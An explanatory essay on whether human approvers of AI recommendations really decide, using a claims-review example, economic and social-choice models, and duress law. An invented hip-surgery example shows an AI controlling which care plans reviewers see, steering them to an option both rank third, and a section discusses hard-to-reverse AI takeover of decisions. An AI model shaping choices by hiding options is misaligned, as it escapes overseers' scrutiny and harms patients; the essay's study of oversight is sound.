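# Who really decides when a human signs off on an AI's recommendation

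## What an approver is, and how a sign-off can be empty

Organisations use AI to recommend decisions about insurance claims, welfare benefits, job applications, medical treatment and other matters. Many require a person, the approver, to sign off on each recommendation before it takes effect, which is usually called keeping a "human in the loop". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and sets the approver's working conditions, and the vendor is the company that built the system. Deployers and regulators count on approvers to catch errors and to answer for the result. But as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. An approver can sign hundreds of decisions a day without making any of them.

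Suppose a health insurer buys an AI system that reads each claim and recommends paying or denying it. A claims reviewer receives 400 of these recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. She can approve a recommendation with one click, but to override one she must send a written justification to a manager. On a typical day she overrides four, and the insurer records all 400 as human decisions.

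A pace of 72 seconds per decision is plausible, since a much faster one has been alleged. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

Her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects or changes, is 1%, but that rate alone doesn't show how many of the AI's errors she caught. If the AI got four claims wrong that day, she may have caught them all, but if it got 40 wrong, she let at least 36 through.

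### Who settles what

The reviewer has formal authority over all 400 claims, which means the recognised right to decide them. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and someone or something else can hold it. Economists drew this distinction for firms well before anyone applied it to AI. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) instead associates real authority with the worker, because the worker understands the context. Both papers could be right about different workplaces.

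In the claims case, five parties share control. The AI supplies the default for each claim, and the outcome matches it on 396 of them. The reviewer can change an outcome from the default, within the time she has. The manager judges her justifications and so helps determine how much trouble an override causes her. Whether the manager can also reverse an override matters a lot, but is left open for now. The insurer, as deployer, chose the workload, the single click, the justification rule and what appears on the reviewer's screen. The vendor chose the data and the objective used to train the system to identify doubtful claims.

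The vendor's share in a decision is easy to overlook. Park distinguishes what a vendor fixes in training, what an organisation configures in its prompts and workflows, and what a user adds through queries and judgment. An organisation can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park ran 20 two-option decision scenarios on an open-weight language model before and after alignment, the training by which a vendor fits a model to values such as safety and honesty. The aligned version was substantially less able to shift its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. These were general-purpose language models, and an insurer that trained its own claims model would not face the limit in the same form. Still, the real decision-maker, meaning whoever's preferences or rules the outcome follows, may be several parties, some of whom may never see a claim.

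### The gate and the switch

An obvious way to find the decider is to ask whose contribution the outcome needed. Baum and Laux (2026) use this idea to classify human roles in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They say a person is *in* the loop, and call them a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They say a person is *on* the loop, and call them a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them.

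At level 5 of an influential scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts anyway. On the scale, this is one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because at level 6 the process can run without the human.

The claims reviewer is a gate because no recommendation takes effect until she clicks. If the rule changed so that recommendations took effect at six o'clock unless she objected, she would become a switch. If she then read the same files with the same care and objected to the same four, every claimant would get the same result as before. But she would be causally necessary only for the four outcomes she changed, whereas under the old rule she was necessary for all 400.

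So the number of claims for which her sign-off is causally necessary can rise from 4 to 400 without any change in how much judging she does. Baum and Laux explicitly count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is, because their definition compares the process with her click to the process without it, and without it nothing goes out. She would pass that test even if she approved every claim without reading it. To learn whether she judged a particular claim, one has to compare what she did with what she would have done if the file had contained something else.

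Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without real judgment, is in the loop without being an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. This is a switch's job, and a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), including Baum, write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". One person can be both approver and overseer, but in the claims office nobody clearly oversees the decisions where oversight is most needed. The manager looks at the four overrides, but nobody takes a second look at the other 396 decisions.

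*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to set a stricter test. It treats the whole workflow as a program that consults a human at certain points. A consultation counts as real only if more than one final output could follow from it, and halting the program does not count as an output. Someone who can only accept a result or stop the process is therefore doing "trivial monitoring". The reviewer's power to turn a denial into a payment passes this test, provided the override stands. If the manager restores the AI's recommendation every time, the consultation is not real, because the final output is the same whatever the reviewer decides.

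The rule about halting seems too strict for insurance. If halting a denial means that the insurer keeps paying for care, then halting is an outcome for the patient. Chiodo and colleagues do allow that a power to stop can matter a great deal for safety. The larger limit is that their test depends on what the reviewer *could* change, so a reviewer who has that power passes even without ever opening a file.

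### Three ways a sign-off can be empty

A sign-off reflects the approver's judgment only if her judgment responds to the file, her click follows her judgment, and the outcome follows her click. Each of these links can break while the others hold, and one break is enough to make the sign-off nominal, meaning that it is recorded as a human decision but does not depend on the approver's judgment.

Suppose first that a reviewer reads carefully, disagrees when she sees reason to, and suffers nothing for it, but her manager reinstates every recommendation she rejects, so refusing does not change the outcome. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, found something close to this at NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after hospital stays. Its algorithm predicted when each patient would be ready to leave rehabilitation. In 2021 frontline staff recorded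 that some seriously ill patients were not ready, including patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, and physician reviewers above them ended payment anyway. A supervisor told staff that one of these physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The parallel is imperfect because the staff were advisers and the physicians held the final signature. But the staff who objected had studied the cases, and they may have been overruled by someone who had not.

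*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from England. In 2020 the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

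A sign-off can also be empty when the reviewer sees the error and has the power to override it, but would be penalized for doing so. She approves a denial she believes is wrong because overrides count against her at her next appraisal. Ross and Herman obtained internal NaviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals. NaviHealth maintains that it uses the tool as a guide, not to make coverage determinations. A lawsuit over the algorithm, filed in November 2023, has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information, Potter reports, but its allegations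 remain unproven.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows that a sign-off can also be empty when no one threatens the individual approver. The scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices, which staff were formally responsible for checking. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override a notice and understood enough to do so. But their performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review.

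Overriding the AI can also simply be inconvenient. If a justification takes the claims reviewer ten minutes, each override takes the time of about eight other claims. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* observes that a workflow encourages a particular outcome when approval takes one click and rejection takes a written justification. Recording overrides is not itself the problem. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the recording and analysis of every override, but also samples of decisions of different kinds, a maximum workload per shift, and authority for operators to halt the system without fear of reprisal. The claims reviewer has to document overrides but has none of these other safeguards.

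Finally, a sign-off can be empty even when the reviewer can override the AI freely and her decision is final. She reads the recommendation, finds it plausible and approves it, but she would have found the opposite recommendation on the same file plausible too. The outcome depends on her judgment, but her judgment simply follows the AI's. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately checking it. Mitchell and colleagues describe two related problems: anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming a view, and approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

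The EDPS cites police in Durham, England, as a classic case of automation bias. From 2017 they used a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed it, although they had the final say. That alone doesn't show automation bias, because officers who judged each case themselves and agreed with the tool would also have followed it frequently.

It is also hard to say what makes a judgment someone's own. Baum and Laux propose a test of independence: could the person, in principle, have reached the same judgment by other means? A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case passes this test, but a surgeon who sees a tumour's boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay does not. Baum and Laux reasonably worry that such dependence erodes the ability to check the system, but few people would call the surgeon's decisions empty. Deference,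 which means adopting a recommendation *because* the AI made it, can also be wise if the AI is more accurate than the person. Dependence on a machine is therefore not enough to show that a judgment is borrowed, and we need a further account of ownership to distinguish the surgeon from a reviewer who would have agreed with anything.

In real workplaces, the breaks often occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. One break can also cause another, since a reviewer who learns that her objections have no effect has less reason to read the next file.

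The breaks are still worth distinguishing because fixing one can leave the others in place. Giving a reviewer the last word doesn't help if she is afraid to use it, and she may still not read the file even after the penalty for refusing is removed. A meaningful sign-off requires someone who can judge the case, can refuse without serious consequences for themselves, and can change the outcome by refusing. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets similar conditions for approval in research and adds that the person must be able to request further checks. It warns that a checkpoint without such powers risks becoming ceremonial.

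### Where other theories might help

Causal structure shows that the reviewer's click was necessary, but not whether she would have clicked regardless of what she thought, or whether the thought was her own. Lawyers and philosophers have long worked on both problems, but they had other kinds of decision-makers in mind, so applying their answers to people who approve AI recommendations is an argument by analogy.

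Duress is the natural legal analogy when an approver would suffer too much for refusing. The doctrine excuses or undoes an act done under illegitimate pressure that left no reasonable alternative. A court applying it to a contract accepts that the signature is real and examines the circumstances behind it, which a count of 400 approvals leaves out. The related doctrine of undue influence undoes a transaction when one party abused another's trust or dependence, and may fit better where a deployer has taught its approvers to rely on the system. The analogy with duress could fail because the pressure must be illegitimate, and employers are generally allowed to set quotas and ask for reasons.

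It could also fail because nobody threatens the claims reviewer. She has a queue of claims, a time limit, and a form that her manager reads. Research on coercive control, which grew out of work on domestic abuse, studies how one party governs another's choices through continuing monitoring, rules, isolation and sanctions. The harms are not comparable, but the idea that many small constraints, each defensible, can add up to control might apply to her too.

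Both ideas require someone to apply the pressure, and the AI is a poor candidate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers an AI whose built-in constraints coerce its users, and identifies the person or organisation that set the constraints as the primary coercer, with the AI as only the means. The same reasoning suggests that the pressure in the claims office comes primarily from the insurer, which chose the workload and the justification rule.

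Theories of relational autonomy, which hold that self-government depends partly on a person's social relations and standing, may explain how a reviewer's judgment can fail to be her own. The surgeon with the overlay has colleagues who would take her doubts seriously and the professional standing to stop the operation. The claims reviewer may have neither. On a relational view, this is relevant to whether her agreement with the AI is her own, even when nobody has threatened her and she sincerely believes what she signs.

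## Formal models of who decides

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from an economic model of the firm. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines when a boss who can always overrule a subordinate actually controls what happens. In the model, this depends on what she knows. If she has looked into a matter, she picks the option she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she hasn't, she usually does best to approve the proposal, and the subordinate then has real authority.

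### Who is informed

The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who proposes projects. In an AI workflow, the natural reading is that the claims reviewer is the principal and the AI is the agent. (She is also the insurer's employee, and so an agent herself, but that relationship can wait.)

There are several possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability $E$, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability $e$. Each chooses how hard to investigate, at a cost of $g_P(E)$ for the principal and $g_A(e)$ for the agent. The principal's favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and the agent's favourite is worth $b$ to him. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets $\alpha B$ on average. If the principal's favourite goes ahead, the agent gets $\beta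 b$ on average. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie above 0 and go up to 1, and they measure how far the two parties' interests coincide. Their expected payoffs are

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$$

With probability $E$, the principal is informed and takes the project worth $B$. With probability $(1-E)e$, she is uninformed but the agent is informed, so she approves his proposal and gets $\alpha B$ on average. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead and both get zero. The last term is the cost of investigating. The second equation gives the agent's payoff from the same events.

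The principal signs every project that goes ahead, but she has real authority only with probability $E$. The agent has it with probability $(1-E)e$.

Suppose the claims reviewer can judge 10% of claims for herself, so $E = 0.1$. An agent in the model admits it when he knows nothing, but a claims AI recommends paying or denying every claim, so let $e = 1$. $\alpha$ must then cover the AI's errors as well as differences in aims. The reviewer has real authority over about 40 of the day's 400 claims, and the AI's recommendations settle the other 360.

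She decides 40 claims but overrides only 4 recommendations, because she also decides a claim when she judges it and agrees with the AI. In the simplest version of the model, $\alpha$ is the probability that both parties favour the same option. She rejected 4 of the 40 recommendations she judged, so $\alpha$ is about 0.9. If the other 360 claims were like those 40, she would have rejected about 36 more recommendations had she been able to judge them. This estimate is rough, because the claims she finds easy to judge probably aren't typical.

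Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a boss overrules subordinates can mislead, because a subordinate who knows that a proposal will be rejected may never make it. Something similar could happen if a vendor retrained the claims AI on the reviewers' past overrides. The AI would stop recommending what they reject, and the override rate would fall because the outcomes followed the reviewers' preferences.

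### When approving unread makes sense

An uninformed principal has three choices. She can pick a project at random, which is a bad idea because at least one would bring a large loss. She can reject everything and get zero. Or she can approve the agent's proposal and get $\alpha B$ on average, which is positive for any $\alpha$ above zero. So a reviewer who approves 360 claims unread may be doing the best she can, rather than being lazy, if the AI's recommendation matches what she would have chosen nine times in ten and she can't investigate further.

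This conclusion assumes that the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing, and that assumption fits insurance badly. Suppose the AI recommends ten denials, the reviewer would agree with nine if she read them, and she thinks one wrongful denial is as bad as ten wrongful payments. Without reading them, she expects one wrongful denial if she approves all ten recommendations and nine wrongful payments if she pays all ten claims. She should therefore reject the AI's advice on all ten, even though it is right 90% of the time.

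Aghion and Tirole discuss such an exception in a footnote. If one of the projects would harm the principal, and she can verify what the agent tells her, she can withhold approval until the agent has disclosed enough to rule that project out. The claims reviewer would similarly reject any recommended denial that arrives without evidence she can check. This would let her use her formal authority without investigating the claim herself, but only if rejecting a recommendation were about as easy as approving it.

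### When the AI's aims diverge from hers

If the AI's objective moves away from the reviewer's, $\alpha$ falls and she has more reason to investigate. Her best level of effort satisfies

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$$

where the left side is what she gains from being informed and the right side is the cost of a little more investigation. For illustration, suppose that her cost rises with the square of $E$, at a rate that makes it worth judging 10% of claims when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

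Suppose the vendor retrains the AI to reduce payouts, and $\alpha$ falls to 0.6. If the reviewer knows this, she raises $E$ to 40%. She then judges 160 claims, overrides 64, and approves 96 recommendations that she would have rejected if she had judged them. If nobody tells her, she keeps judging 40 claims, overrides 16, and approves 144 that she would have rejected. The rise from 4 overrides a day to 16 might alert her, but nothing else in the model would.

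Knowing about the change also doesn't help if she has no time to act on it. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal with many subordinates, whose burden depends on how much she investigates in total. If the insurer doubled the reviewer's queue to 800 claims and nothing else changed, she would still judge only 40, which is now 5%. The insurer can therefore halve the share of claims over which she has real authority without changing her formal authority. The principal also investigates less thoroughly when she has less time before a project loses its value, and if $\alpha$ is high enough she approves without checking at all.

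Adding a second reviewer might not help either. When several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each has an incentive to leave the checking to the others. With the same cost function and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, two reviewers who each bear half the consequences would judge about 9.3% of claims between them, slightly less than one reviewer alone. (Aghion and Tirole show that this can reverse if the cost of checking rises steeply enough, because splitting the work then saves a lot.)

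Their model does contain an argument for overloading managers. The agent's effort satisfies $(1-E)b = g_A'(e)$, so he works harder when the principal interferes less. They conclude that it is optimal for a firm to overload its managers somewhat, as a credible promise not to interfere. This argument doesn't carry over to a trained AI, which doesn't study claims more carefully when reviewers overrule it less often. An insurer that overloads its reviewers saves on wages but gets no extra effort from the AI.

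*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) rearranges the model so that only the human's effort varies. The organisation is now the principal, the employee is the agent who must be motivated, and the AI learns the value of each option with probability $s$, at no effort. The employee's gain from a little more effort is $(1-s\beta)b$ if she has the final say and $(1-s)b$ if the AI has it. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, having the final say never makes her less diligent. But in both cases her effort falls as the AI improves, a risk that Athey and colleagues describe as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

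A simple cost function illustrates the size of this effect. With $b = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and an AI that finds the answer half the time, the employee finds it herself in 55% of cases if she has the final say and in 50% if she doesn't. If the AI finds the answer 95% of the time, these figures fall to 14.5% and 5%. So formal authority still makes some difference with a very good AI, but the approver remains uninformed in most cases.

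As a result, a better AI can leave the organisation worse off. In one case Athey and colleagues work through, a person without an AI would always find the answer, but she would pick the option that suits her and give the organisation only a share $\alpha$ of its best payoff. If she keeps the final say, the organisation gains from adding an AI only if $s$ is larger than $\alpha$. They also describe conditions under which the organisation should choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or one biased against the employee's interests, to keep her working. Such a choice seems hard to defend where claimants or patients suffer from the errors, and the model doesn't include their payoffs.

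### Who chooses the options

An informed principal in these models can pick any project she likes, but in practice an approver often sees only what the system shows her. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), at the American policy research institute RAND, study this problem in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

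A coalition is *decisive* if the group chooses one option over another whenever every member of the coalition prefers it. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking how much people still decide: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in the minimal ones.

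Moon and Boudreaux also identify three ways in which AI can reduce human control, including human disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement. Suppose an insurer requires two reviewers to agree on every care plan, so that the only decisive coalition is the pair. If the insurer removes one reviewer, the other becomes decisive alone. This is human disenfranchisement, and it shrinks the minimal coalition from two members to one. If the insurer instead keeps both reviewers, gives the AI a vote and decides by majority, any two of the three are decisive. This is AI enfranchisement. The minimal coalitions still have two members each, but their composition changes. Two of the three coalitions now include the AI, so one reviewer and the AI can outvote the other reviewer.

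The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which the AI has no vote but influences which options reach the people who vote. In an invented example, a patient recovering from a hip operation has four possible plans. The AI passes two of them to the two reviewers, who must agree on which to choose.

| Plan | First reviewer's ranking | Second reviewer's ranking | Ranking by the AI's score | Do the reviewers see it? |
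|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 more days in rehabilitation | 1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 10 more days, then a nurse at home | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 10 more days, no nurse | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Discharge today | 4 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

Both reviewers vote for ten more days without a nurse, the plan the AI scored highest. This plan is each reviewer's third choice, and either of the plans left out would have beaten it by two votes to none. The system can get this result just by pairing its top-scoring plan with one the reviewers like even less.

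Between the two plans they see, the reviewers are fully decisive, and the minimal coalition is entirely human. But they aren't decisive between the plan with a nurse and the one without, since both reviewers prefer the nurse and the patient doesn't get one. So the metrics can detect agenda control only if someone calculates them over all the plans the AI could have offered, which a record of votes doesn't allow. Boudreaux says in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

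For the same reason, one of Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations seems weaker than it looks. They suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, but the two reviewers would satisfy any such minimum if the regulator counted only votes. Their recommendation to develop tests of when AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people would help the hip patient more. RAND describes work on "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

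Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An office where the same two reviewers must always agree would also meet this condition, so it matters who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. Boudreaux worries about an end state with AIs in control. He gives three reasons it might be hard to reverse: the AIs would have to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many processes would be costly.

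Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled agenda control in local budget referendums, where residents can only approve or reject the proposal in front of them. What residents will accept depends on what happens if they reject it. An approver who sees a single AI recommendation is in much the same position. If rejecting a care plan sends the patient's file to the back of the queue, the approver may accept a plan she thinks is inadequate because it is better than a delay.

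*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* points out that an actor can shape a decision by controlling the evidence as well as the alternatives. The reviewer can choose between paying and denying a claim, but if the AI's summary of the file leaves out a doctor's letter, she may have lost her reason to pick one of them.

The deployer may not control the agenda either, because it can't undo the vendor's training. Park uses a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions to calculate how far a trained system's behaviour must shift before it stops favouring its usual recommendation. An AI that picks one option 90% of the time needs a shift of about 0.51 units, compared with 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. An insurer that wants different recommendations for unusual patients may therefore find that its instructions make no difference on the questions where the AI's default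 is strongest.

### One question or many

If an approver sees too little at the end of a process, an obvious remedy is to involve her earlier. Chiodo and colleagues describe the difference between late and early involvement using an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In a workflow, the human is the outside source, and they call a question that passes their test for a real consultation a "real query".

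They classify workflows by the number of real queries. With none, the human is only monitoring. If the program makes exactly one, then stops and outputs the human's answer, the workflow is an "endpoint action". With more than one, and possibly no limit set in advance, it is an "involved interaction". In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject one route is monitoring, while a driver who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver helps settle where and when to travel before the program works out the details.

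The claims reviewer performs an endpoint action, provided her override stands. The hip patient's two reviewers also perform one, since their choice between two plans changes the output. A real query can therefore leave reviewers very little to decide. An involved interaction might have helped the hip patient's reviewers, because they could have told the system that the patient lives alone before it narrowed the plans to two.

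In principle, a single choice at the end could replace any fixed series of questions. But Chiodo and colleagues point out that 20 yes-or-no questions would become a list of $2^{20}$ options, which is more than a million. That is too many for a person to read, even one who could easily answer the 20 questions.

They favour involved interaction but claim it has an unavoidable drawback. More real queries break one large black box into several smaller ones, which makes it easier to explain what went into the result. But the queries also entangle the human's and the machine's contributions so much that it is harder to say who was responsible for a failure.

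"Unavoidable" seems too strong. Suppose the reviewer must record in the claims system whether the diagnosis matches the medical records, whether the policy covers the treatment, and whether a cheaper treatment would be suitable. The system then applies a fixed, published rule to her answers. If a patient complains, an auditor can change one answer, run the program again and see whether the result changes. The reviewer is at fault if she misread the policy, and the insurer is at fault if the rule mishandled correct answers. This workflow requires more from her than a single click on an unexplained score, and its decisions are easier both to explain and to attribute.

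The trade-off is more convincing when each question depends on the previous answer, as in a long conversation with a language model. Changing the first answer would then lead to questions the reviewer was never asked, so the auditor would have to guess the replies. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how the questions depend on one another rather than how many there are.

Simpler workflows also may not make responsibility clear. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues classify the person at the wheel as a monitor, which on their account should make attribution relatively simple. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian for 4.1 seconds and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. The driver, not the company, bore criminal and civil liability, which Chiodo and colleagues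 treat as scapegoating. The driver was easy to blame but had controlled only a small part of what went wrong.

### What the models hold fixed

All of these models take the approver's preferences as given. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a reviewer who learned from the AI what a doubtful claim looks like would simply have a higher $\alpha$. The model would count her as better off, with less reason to check. A coalition remains decisive however its members came by their preferences, so the two reviewers would keep their place in Moon and Boudreaux's metrics even if the system had taught both of them to dislike long stays. Chiodo and colleagues explicitly assume that the function representing the human is fixed. The assumption matters in practice, since experts mostly adopted leanings that a coin flip had assigned to their AI agent in a trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned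 to Whom?*

The models also leave out any penalty for refusing. Two reviewers who are afraid to vote against the AI still count as decisive, because the definition depends only on what would happen if they did. Similarly, a question still counts as a real query even if the reviewer would lose her job over one of the answers.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can overrule her agent without penalty, but a penalty is easy to add. Suppose that overriding a wrong recommendation is worth $B$ to the claims reviewer, and that each override brings a penalty $c$, in the form of trouble with her manager or lost time. If $c$ is larger than $B$, she approves recommendations that she knows are wrong. A smaller penalty still makes her investigate less, because she gains less from finding a wrong recommendation. If $c$ is half of $B$, that gain halves, and with the same cost function as before,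 she judges 20 claims a day instead of 40 and overrides two instead of four. The insurer would see its override rate fall from 1% to 0.5% and could easily conclude that the AI had improved.

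## What the law of duress says about choices made under pressure

An economic model treats any penalty for overriding the AI as a disincentive, whether it is ten minutes of paperwork, a bad appraisal or a threat to the claims reviewer's life. In court, the kind of penalty matters a great deal. Judges have long decided when pressure changes the legal effect of what someone did. Their cases involved robbers, shipowners and airlines, but some of their reasoning also applies to the reviewer.

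Suppose the insurer starts disciplining any reviewer who clears fewer than 400 claims a day or overrides more than 1% of recommendations. By mid-afternoon, the reviewer has used up her four overrides. The next recommendation is to stop paying for a patient's rehabilitation. She reads the file, concludes that the patient needs another ten days, and approves the recommendation anyway.

### Duress as a defence to a crime

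The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, gave the leading modern account of criminal duress in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He admitted forcing his way into a house, armed with a knife, to steal from a safe, but said the woman's boyfriend, who had talked of committing three murders, had threatened to harm him and his family if he refused. The trial judge gave the jury four questions. Did the threats drive Hasan to do it? Would they have driven a reasonable person of his age and background to do it? Could he have avoided it without harm to his family? Had he voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew that threats were likely? The jury convicted him, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the Lords restored it.

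The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes the limits of the duress defence. The defendant must have feared death or serious physical injury to himself or someone close to him, and the danger must have been imminent. A threat of serious psychological injury isn't enough. The defence fails if he passed up a reasonable chance to escape the threat, and it is never available for murder.

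The reviewer's case fails under these rules because losing a job isn't death or serious injury, and she has had months to complain to someone. But the rule that the threat must direct the defendant to commit the crime in question is more useful to her than it looks. In *R v Cole* (1994), a loan shark threatened a man and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt, and the man robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence because the loan shark had told him to repay the debt, not to rob anyone.

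The quota of 400 claims resembles the loan shark's demand. The insurer wants the claims cleared, and signing some of them unread is the reviewer's own way of coping. The cap on overrides is different because once she has used her four, she can stay within it only by accepting the AI's recommendation. NaviHealth's target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection was closer to the cap, while Robodebt staff had volume targets, like the quota.

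But this distinction can excuse too much on the part of whoever sets the quota. If judging a claim properly takes ten minutes, an honest reviewer can clear 48 in an eight-hour day. A quota of 400 then requires unread approvals, just as the cap requires wrong ones. It is therefore useful to ask whether someone could meet a given target while judging every case.

The Lords also denied the defence to people who associate with criminals when they foresaw, or should have foreseen, the risk of being compelled by threats of violence. In *R v Hasan*, Lord Bingham described such a defendant as having "voluntarily surrendered his will to the domination of another". The rule exists to discourage people from joining gangs. There is no comparable reason to discourage them from reviewing claims, which weakens any similar argument an insurer might make about a reviewer who took the job knowing about the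 cap.

### Duress in contract

A person can escape a contract because of pressure much milder than a threat of death. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court agreed on three elements of economic duress. The pressure must have been illegitimate, it must have caused the claimant to enter the contract, and the claimant must have had no reasonable alternative.

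Times Travel was a travel agent that sold little except tickets to and from Pakistan, and only one airline flew the route. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, during a dispute over unpaid commission the airline cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement. It had a right to do both. Times Travel would have gone out of business otherwise, so it signed a new agreement that gave up its claims to the commission. Nobody disputed that the pressure had caused the signature or that Times Travel had had no reasonable alternative. Times Travel still lost the case, because the judges didn't consider the pressure illegitimate.

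A threat to do something lawful can be illegitimate, as blackmail shows, but courts rarely find that it is. Lord Hodge, for the majority, identified only two situations in which English courts had recognised this "lawful-act duress". In one, someone exploits knowledge of a crime by the other party or a close relative. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, then makes them drop the claim. Lord Burrows agreed with the result but would have asked instead whether the airline had deliberately made the agent more vulnerable and had also acted in bad faith, meaning that it didn't genuinely believe it had a defence to the claim.

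Employers may generally set targets and discipline people who miss them, so the reviewer would probably also fail to show that the pressure was illegitimate. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) describes American cases consistent with this. In *Bennett v. Coors Brewing Co.*, for example, an employer offered a severance package on condition that the employee sign away legal claims, and the court saw nothing wrongful in this standard practice.

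An employee's fear of losing his job can support a claim of duress, however. In the Canadian case *Stott v Merit Investment Corp*, which Lord Hodge discusses, a manager unexpectedly told an employee to sign a contract to pay off a client's debt. The employee had no chance to consult a lawyer and had good reason to fear for his job. The court would have treated this as duress if he hadn't later behaved as though he accepted the contract.

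If Lord Burrows's test were extended to the claims office, the result would depend on what the insurer believes about its own AI. An insurer that honestly thinks the algorithm predicts recovery well isn't acting in bad faith when it insists on the predictions. Its conduct would be much harder to defend if its own audits showed that the predictions were often wrong and it kept the queue of claims too long for anyone to check them.

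### Causes, alternatives and protests

The other elements are more useful for understanding sign-offs. The Privy Council decided the classic case on causation, *Barton v Armstrong*, in 1973 (reported in 1976). Barton, the managing director of an Australian company, signed a deed to buy out its former chairman, Armstrong, who had threatened to have him murdered. Barton also had business reasons to sign. The majority held that it was enough for the threats to be one of his reasons, even if he might have signed without them, and that Armstrong had to prove they had contributed nothing. Courts generally require a stronger causal link when the pressure is only economic.

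The two standards give different answers about the reviewer. In the earlier example, a penalty halved what an override was worth to her, and she went from four overrides a day to two. If a penalty counts as a cause only when it changes the outcome, it caused about two approvals a day. Under the *Barton* standard, it could count as a cause of many more, including every file she chose not to look into because of the penalty for disagreeing. *Barton* also puts the burden of proof on the party that applied the pressure. That makes sense here because only the insurer can test the effect, by suspending the cap for some of its teams for a month and comparing their overrides with everyone else's.

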